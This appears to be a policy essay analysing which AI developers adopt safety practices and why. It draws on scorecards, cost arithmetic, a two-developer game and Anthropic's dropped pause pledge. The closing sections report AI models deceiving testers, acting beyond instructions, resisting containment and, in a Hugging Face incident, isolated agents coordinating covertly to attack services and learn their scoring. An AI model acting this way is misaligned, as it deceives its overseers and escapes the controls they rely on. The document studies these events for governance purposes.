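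In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. They recommended that the most advanced developers soon reach the second, which requires more private information and a wider look at risks across the company. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For such work, auditors might need staff interviews and records of how the company allocates computing and makes decisions. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could benefit from demand for audits. Even so, the proposal shows that a company can give outsiders access and still be far from letting them verify its main claims.

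### A binding rule to stop

A rule to halt release or training needs a threshold, such as a model's ability to run a major cyberattack by itself. Someone has to measure whether a model has reached it, order the halt, and decide which safeguards would allow work to resume. The rule is binding only if the people who want to continue cannot waive it on their own.

Writing the rule costs almost nothing, which makes the practice look much cheaper than it is. The real cost comes when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of having to stop for eight weeks, and that each week would cost $50 million in delayed sales and idle staff. The expected annual cost is

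0.10 × 8 × $50 million = $40 million,

but in nine years out of ten the company pays nothing, and in the tenth it pays $400 million. Executives may support the rule sincerely for years before finding out whether they will accept that bill. The estimate also leaves out the lead that rivals might gain. On the other hand, a company can move some staff and computing to other work during a halt, as long as the rule does not cover that work too.

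OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that a large developer can stop part of its work, but not that anyone could have stopped the company against its leaders' wishes. To overrule them, a board committee or safety officer would need access to the test results, protection from dismissal and the power to enforce a decision. At most companies, nobody below the chief executive can halt the main project. A company that sees its task as building the most capable model will also find such a halt harder to accept than one that defines its purpose more broadly. This point applies Horowitz's concept of critical task focus to AI.

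A binding rule also needs good evaluations and monitoring, which have their own demands. It therefore requires a lot of money, at least when it takes effect, and a lot of organizational change. Some of that change may also have to survive pressure to withdraw the rule when competitors keep going.

### Which practices should spread fastest?

If these ratings are about right, the theory predicts that red-teaming will spread fastest and that only a few developers will adopt binding rules to stop. Rich developers would adopt evaluations first, and whether a developer adopts staged deployment would depend on whether it publishes its weights. The most distinctive prediction is that flexible companies will take up embedded assessors before richer but more rigid companies do, because assessors cost little. Developers would also adopt weaker versions of a practice before more demanding ones, such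 as a red team that only gives advice before one that can delay a launch.

A rule to stop needs evaluations to trigger it, so nearly every developer that follows such a rule probably already runs serious evaluations. Many developers that run evaluations probably have no such rule. If a developer has the rule but doesn't run serious evaluations, that suggests it mostly doesn't follow the rule.

A match between this overall order and developers' published records would not prove much, because some of the adoption was already public when these ratings were made, and self-interest would produce much the same order. Embedded assessors offer a better test, because their direct cost is small and outside approval could help a company win customers. If a developer often reorganizes to launch new products but refuses to let assessors in, it more likely lacks the motive than the capacity.

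| Practice | Money | Organizational change | What someone has to give up | Expected spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Low | Low, or medium if findings can delay a launch | Product managers may have to make late changes | Fast |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Medium, heavier for small frontier developers | Medium | Research managers let tests interrupt their work | Medium, rich developers first |
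| Staged deployment | Low to medium, mostly from delay | Medium, or high for developers that rely on open weights | Sales teams lose control of the launch date | Medium, developers that host their own models first |
| Outside assessors with inside access | Low for a small team | High | Executives lose some control over what the public learns | Medium, flexible developers first |
| Binding rule to stop | High when it takes effect | High | Chief executives let someone overrule them | Slow, perhaps only a few developers |

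## Which developers have adopted the most, and what do they have in common?

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in each of the three main attempts to score developers' safety practices. The order below them depends on what the scorers looked at. Google DeepMind comes third when experts grade its practices as a whole but fifth when researchers grade only its safety framework.

### Grades from a panel of experts

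The broadest scoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on the US scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

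No company scored higher than Anthropic, which got 2.66, roughly a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed, and Mistral scored lowest at 0.33.

The grades for risk assessment come closest to measuring adoption, because they cover tests that companies have run rather than tests they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ there, while four companies got an F. Even among the leaders, none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its evaluations. The institute collected its evidence before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors that autumn.

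The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, and small differences in the averages mean little.

### Twelve frameworks, line by line

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored only the text of the twelve published safety frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for addressing it with few details, and 75% for addressing it well with minor gaps. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance.

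Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores look low partly because the criteria describe what mature industries do. A fairer benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can earn a high score for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced with one that no longer commits it to pausing on its own.

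### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally. They gave a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points and Apple four.

Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or about 76%. Random guessing would produce agreement on about half, so the promises were often too vague to score with confidence. Some points also mean little, since many of the fourteen companies with full marks for watermarking got them because they made no audio or image models to watermark. The harder indicators separate companies better. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the pledge, and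 eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

The table gives the scores of every company in the first two scorings and of selected companies in the third.

| Company | Expert panel, 2026 (A = 4.0) | Safety framework, 2025 | White House promises, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
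| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 67% |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – |
| IBM | – | – | 53% |
| Apple | – | – | 13% |

### Do the scores measure safety or paperwork?

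All three scorings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Five of the nine companies in the expert panel's index returned the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. If returning the survey were unrelated to scores, that would happen one time in 126. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave the experts more to reward. Z.ai, which returned the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

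Ranking companies by transparency gives a very different order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, many of which concern training data, computing and customers rather than safety. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all ranked in the middle.

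Companies that prepared their own reports for this index tended to score higher, so part of the score reflects effort spent on the index. Anthropic came fourth without preparing one. Being open about a model is evidently separate from following safety practices. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything researchers ask for, but IBM had documented only about half of its White House promises.

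Stelling and colleagues respond to the complaint about paperwork by arguing that companies should publish what the researchers looked for, since outsiders cannot hold a company to a policy they have never seen. This is a good reason to give secretive companies low grades, but it is less useful for explaining adoption, because a secretive company such as Apple may do more than its documents show.

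Another objection is that the graders may not be impartial. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Some indicators also reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one covers answering the institute's survey and another covers endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled.

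The experts' views could well explain the low grades, but they are a weaker explanation for how the companies rank. Five companies appear in both the panel's index and SaferAI's study, and their order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta switch places. The two rankings are not fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on frameworks. But Wang and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no method and found the same top two companies.

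### Money and size

The richest companies do not lead, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. Microsoft and Amazon are far larger than Anthropic, but they score barely half as much for their frameworks and also trail it on the White House promises. Apple comes last on those promises, though it had signed only five months before the scoring period ended, while the others had at least 15 months.

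Anthropic is well funded now, but it was a much smaller company when it published the first safety framework in 2023. Some practices that companies skip are also very cheap. A whistleblower policy costs little more than some lawyers' time, yet by June 2026 only two of the nine companies in the panel's index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one.

Lack of money may still hold back companies near the bottom. Magic and Cohere, two fairly small developers, score 11% and 8% for their frameworks. But Adobe and Palantir could afford to do much more than they have documented. Both scored 37% on the White House commitments, the same as the struggling start-up Stability AI.

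Framework scores vary less among giant companies than among the rest, but are no higher or lower on average. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are all giants or belong to one, score between 16% and 21%, while the other seven companies range from 8% to 34%. Both groups average about 19%. Wan and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their own results: major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The White House scores do not fit this pattern, since Google got 77% and Apple 13%.

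### Age, and how little nine companies can prove

Horowitz expected older organizations to find change harder. If this holds for AI developers, younger companies should score higher. As a rough check, the table ranks the nine companies in the panel's index by age, oldest first, and by score, highest first, with d as the difference between the two ranks. The three companies that started in 2023 tie for age ranks 7, 8 and 9, so each gets the average, 8.

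| Company | Started | Age rank | Score rank | d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 2004 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| xAI | 2023 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |

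Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 56, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 56) / (9 × 80) ≈ 0.53.

An exact correction for the tie gives the same rounded figure. Older developers score higher, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

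The result is weak evidence, though. If age had no connection with scores, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still turn up about 15% of the time. With nine companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to meet the usual 5% standard.

It also depends entirely on the three newest companies, which hold the last three places. Without them, the squared differences add up to 54 across six companies, and the correlation becomes −0.54. Among developers that started before 2023, the younger ones tend to score higher, as the theory predicts. This evidence is even weaker, because a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

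The correlation also depends on the choice of founding year. Using the parent companies' ages for Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud raises the original correlation to 0.56. But Horowitz reset a state's age after a change of regime, and some developers have gone through similar changes. Google merged DeepMind with another of its laboratories in 2023, and Meta reorganized its AI work under a new laboratory in 2025. If those two years replace the founding years, the correlation falls to 0.27.

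Newer companies have also had less time to adopt safety practices, so it is better to compare companies at the same age than on the same date. Anthropic published its framework about two years after it was founded. xAI published the final version of its own at about the same age, though it had other companies' frameworks to copy, while Anthropic had to write the first one. Mistral and DeepSeek had not published one after three years. Age alone therefore does not explain which of these companies published a framework.

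### Founding purpose and safety staff

The top three companies in the panel's index were all concerned early on with the dangers of AI or its benefits to the public. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and DeepMind's founders discussed the dangers of AI from early on. A founding purpose is useful evidence because it comes before the practices it might explain.

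The main counterexample is xAI. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before starting the company, yet the panel gave it a failing grade and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Microsoft had no such origins but documented 73% of what it promised the White House. A founder's concern seems to help only if it affects how the company is run. Even then, it could help by making people want safety practices or by making the organization better at adopting them, and the scores don't show which.

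The number of safety staff would be a more direct measure, but companies do not publish comparable figures. The panel slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework. Wang and colleagues found evidence that trust and safety teams had real power at only two companies, Google and Inflection, and Inflection still scored just 37% overall.

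The authority of safety staff may matter more than their number. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive for AI risk, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or release models. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having such an executive. Rosen would expect a practice to do well where its specialists reach senior positions, and Anthropic fits that pattern. But appointing such an officer is itself a safety practice that earns points in the scoring, so it cannot count as an independent cause of a high score.

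### Closeness to the frontier

Developers with the most capable models tend to score higher. Stelling and colleagues classify Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier companies. The frameworks of these five score 25% on average, compared with 15% for the other seven.

The developers that have adopted the most may have more reason to act. A company whose model is close to being able to help with a cyberattack needs to know when the model reaches that point, and governments and journalists watch the company more closely. A company with a weaker model can more reasonably put off an expensive evaluation. Cohere's framework, for example, explicitly leaves out nuclear risks and the risk that a model could copy itself, on the grounds that research on such dangers is still immature. Cohere loses points for these omissions, but they may be sensible for its own models.

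The panel applied the same standards to all nine companies, so its grades do not account for how much each company needs safety practices. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. Some of the gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic may be due to DeepSeek's models being less dangerous rather than to the company being less diligent.

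Closeness to the frontier does not fully explain which developers adopt the most safety practices. Wan and colleagues included xAI because they considered it at the technical frontier, but it tied for last place in their index. The organizational capacity that helps a company build strong models could also make safety practices easier to adopt. Frontier companies might then lead because of that capacity rather than the danger their models pose.

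### Membership in the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies have the six highest scores for keeping the White House promises. They average 74%, while the other ten companies average about 40%. If membership and scores were unrelated, the chance of the six members having the six highest scores would be 1 in 8,008.

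That rules out chance, but companies already active on safety may have been the ones that joined. Some of the lead comes from the scoring, because membership was the main way to earn a point for sharing information about risks. This effect is small, since one point is worth 3.3 percentage points and even Amazon and Meta are 13 percentage points ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring of the other companies.

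The forum may also help its members. It has published technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks, and its staff can pass on what one company has learned to another. If this help were the main reason for the difference, companies should improve after joining. Amazon and Meta joined less than eight months before the scoring period ended and score below all four founders. That is consistent with the forum helping its members, but also with the simpler explanation that the companies most eager to adopt safety practices founded it. Scores from before and after each company joined would help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has published them.

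All six members also signed the White House commitments in the first round, in July 2023. Inflection is the only first-round signer that did not join the forum. It scored 37%, no better than several companies that signed later, so signing early was not enough by itself to produce a high score. Inflection is an awkward comparison, though, because its leaders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

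### Home country

American companies do better on average. In the panel's index, the five American or American-owned companies average 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese companies and 0.33 for Mistral, the only European one. But the United States, China and Europe each have a company with a failing grade, and the American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider gap than the one between the American and Chinese averages.

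Mistral's place is striking because the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. The Chinese companies' grades are harder to interpret because the companies work under different rules and expectations about what to publish. G42 shows that a company far from Silicon Valley can write a strong framework. It comes third overall and second on governance, with 38%, ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

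G42 also had unusual help from SaferAI, which contributed to writing G42's framework and whose researchers later scored it. The researchers disclose this conflict of interest, which makes G42's rank less reliable. SaferAI's help may also show that a company can use outside expertise instead of developing its own. Stelling and colleagues also caution that companies that are not at the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

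### Open weights and Mistral's complaint

Mistral told Axios that the panel's approach penalizes developers of open models. The company argued that customers can adapt such models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint has some merit. One of the panel's indicators gives companies credit for preventing users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and a company that publishes the model's weights can hardly do this.

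Most of the index has nothing to do with releasing weights, though. Mistral could publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing channel and answer a survey without changing how it releases models. It promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so. Meta has also released the weights of major models, and its score was four times Mistral's.

Mistral also does badly in the transparency index, where openness tends to help. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones (about 50 versus 35). Much of the difference comes from IBM, and without it the open developers average about 39. Mistral's score fell by 37 points from the year before, and the researchers scored it on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company had not published.

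Tests of the models themselves also provide some evidence. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in tests of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The tests do not rely on company documents, so poor paperwork cannot explain the result. However, they measure only how a model behaves, so they do not show which practices its developer followed.

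### Practices nobody has adopted and methods nobody has invented

A company can lack a safety practice because it has not adopted a known method or because no good method exists yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest a way to tell which reason applies. For each group of criteria, they compared the median score with the score a company would get by combining the best provisions from all twelve frameworks.

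The difference is largest for governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and AI companies have copied some of these arrangements. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI and Naver have board committees, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but no company has all of these arrangements. The researchers see this as a failure to adopt existing methods.

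For risk analysis, the median score is 17% and the combined best is only 39%. None of the twelve frameworks defines acceptable risk in terms of both a harm's severity and its likelihood. None scores above 10% on setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The researchers suggest that the industry may lack these practices because nobody has invented the methods they require.

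The distinction is useful, but the scores make it look clearer than it is. A committee is easy to describe in a document, which may be one reason the best governance scores are so high. And companies could fill some of the gaps in their risk analysis without inventing anything. xAI's framework names a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Either company could also say what probability of such a disaster it would accept. Estimating the actual probability for a given model may need new science, because AI companies don't have decades of accident records to use, as airlines do.

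Adoption-capacity theory can explain only why organizations fail to adopt methods that already exist. Governance looks like a good case for it. A risk committee costs little, but executives have to share power with it, so the theory would predict a low median. A lack of know-how is a poor explanation for the low governance scores of Amazon (21%) and Microsoft (25%), which already have boards, auditors and compliance departments. Either they have trouble extending these routines to AI or they have not tried very hard.

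Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. All twelve scored zero, although meeting this criterion required no new science and almost no money. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's reports.

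## Do competitors, customers and courts matter more than capacity?

Competitors, customers and courts probably do matter more than capacity for the most expensive practices. The main alternative to Horowitz's theory is that large AI developers can adopt nearly any safety practice and do so when it is profitable. A company that can train a frontier model and sell it to millions of people can presumably also set up a risk committee or wait eight weeks before a launch. If it doesn't wait, that is probably because the delay would cost it more than any penalty from customers, courts or regulators for going ahead.

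This explanation also fits the fact that several leading developers have weakened or dropped promises within a few years of making them. Such quick reversals are hard to explain with capacity theory, because organizations usually change slowly.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that three pressures for safety found in most industries were each weaker for AI. In most industries, customers pay more for safe products, courts make companies compensate the people they harm, and regulators punish carelessness. With AI, customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to understand the technology.

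Competition discourages safety work if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, because safety work takes time. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage may not last, since later companies can often copy the leader and do better. Drug makers also want to be first, but they mostly don't skip trials. The researchers attribute this to the law and the market, which already make unsafe products expensive for drug makers.

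### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Each can test its model for two months before release or release it immediately, and both have the staff and money to run the tests. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | 60, 60 | 5, 75 |
| A releases at once | 75, 5 | 30, 30 |

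If B tests, A earns 75 by releasing at once and 60 by testing, because an early release wins customers while B waits. If B releases at once, A earns 30 by doing the same and 5 by testing. A therefore earns more by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip them and earn 30 each, rather than the 60 each they would have earned if both had tested, because accidents with untested models drive customers away from the whole industry.

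Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will test. Call A's profit a if both test, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. Askell and colleagues' condition for A to test is

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With these figures, A loses $15 million by testing even if it is certain that B will test too. Trust alone does not help.

Now suppose that courts make developers pay for accidents with untested models, and that a developer that skips the tests expects this to cost it L million dollars on average. That lowers both c and d by L, and A tests when

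L > 25 − 10p.

Neither developer tests if L is below 15, and both test if L is above 25, regardless of how much they trust each other. Between 15 and 25, the result depends on trust. For example, a 2% chance of having to pay $1 billion gives an L of 20, and A then tests only if it thinks B is more likely than not to test too.

Liability is less effective against very large disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court could collect only $500 million from A, the same 2% chance would give an L of 10, and A would skip the tests no matter how much damage its model might do.

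Customer demand works the same way. If buyers paid an extra $30 million for a tested model, both developers would test. But buyers have to know which models were tested. If half of that money came from buyers who could not tell, the premium would shrink to $15 million and testing would no longer be the better choice.

Developers also release one model after another, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose that each keeps testing as long as the other does, and that after a single lapse both stop testing for good. Without any liability, a developer that skips the tests gains $15 million once and then loses $30 million on every later release. If it values a dollar from the next release at δ times a dollar today, testing pays when

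15 ≤ 30 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ has to be at least one third. Most companies are more patient than that. However, each developer has to be able to see whether the other really tested, and both have to expect the competition to continue. Askell and colleagues warned that if AI improves very quickly, or if one breakthrough could put a company far ahead, developers may act as though they were playing only once.

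### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic is a good test of this account, since it published the first safety framework and leads most of the scorings. Its policy used to commit it to pausing the development or release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The company had already met one demanding set of requirements in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections against the theft of its models and their use in making chemical and biological weapons. It later judged the cost reasonable.

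In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It justified the change by arguing, much as in the game above, that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

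In a post about the new version, Anthropic gave three reasons for it. First, it said, tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the company said that American politics had turned against regulation. Third, it said that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for future models alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

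That last reason is about capacity, so incentives don't fully explain the case. But a company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop, as the pledge required. Anthropic was not confident that stopping while competitors continued would do any good. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

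Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The first condition removes most of the loss from acting alone, and the second makes p close to 1. With the original payoffs, a developer would skip the tests even then. Anthropic is in effect claiming to be in the middle range, where a careful company will act if it trusts the others to do the same.

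The second condition is hard to meet. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be only 59%.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old pledge was. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 the company could also do so if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought the company was likely to pause. They add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response. They disliked the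 new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep.

Others had taken the pledge more literally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and one critic commented that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

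Rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it likes, unless rewriting it would hurt the company. Anthropic's reputation did suffer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

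So far, Anthropic has retreated from a promise about the future without weakening its existing safeguards. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, Axios reported. These three companies and Anthropic hold the top four places in the institute's index. A lack of capacity is a poor explanation for their retreat, because they had adopted the most safety practices. However, only companies that had promised to pause could weaken or drop that commitment.

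### Rules that depend on what competitors do

Some developers have written the incentive problem into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. At least six of the thirteen organizations with a framework in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk compared with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They or their parent companies are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum that did best at keeping their White House promises.

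The clauses vary in strength. Anthropic's was the escape clause described above, and the table summarizes the others.

| Company | How competitors can affect its safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It may lower a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without a comparable one. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival. |
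| Google DeepMind | In February 2025 it said that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but may still lower security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. |
| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft and Amazon | They consider what a model adds to tools that are already available, which can include other companies' models. |

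The argument for such clauses is that if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, an expensive safeguard protects nobody and puts the careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI both made a version of the first point, that the safeguard protects nobody, in their frameworks.

Williams and colleagues reply that the argument holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument fails more plainly for accidents. A second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, whatever the first one does. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

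A company also needs to know what its rival's model can do and how well the model is protected. Developers have trouble judging even their own models, and they keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that would save money by concluding that its rival is careless may not look hard for evidence to the contrary.

Even accurate judgments could lower standards over time. If each of ten releases raised the existing level of risk by 5%, an increase its developer considers small, the total would rise by 63%. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned of such "risk creep" and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonizing their practices. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage, but a company can keep that promise and still lower its standards a long way if the rival is careless enough.

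A company that uses one of these clauses may be held liable for the harm that follows. If it recognized a danger, guarded against it and then weakened the safeguard because of a competitor, it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

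### Models held back from release

Developers have also given up launches. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

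OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, though a company that cared only about beating its rivals to market might have released it anyway. OpenAI would have had less commercial reason to hold back a model that served its users well but could help one of them build a weapon. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. Customers also did not wait long, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company will act against its own interest.

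On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released. A company that keeps such a model off the market loses sales, but its staff may still be able to use the model to write code and do research, which could help the company compete. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company would make a clearer sacrifice by no longer training or using the model, as OpenAI did with some of its systems in the summer of 2026.

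### What did the Hugging Face break-in change?

OpenAI's pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious known accident of its kind. The models under test also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

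OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew. It stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026). During its two-week pause in training, it strengthened its research systems and had red teams attack them. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

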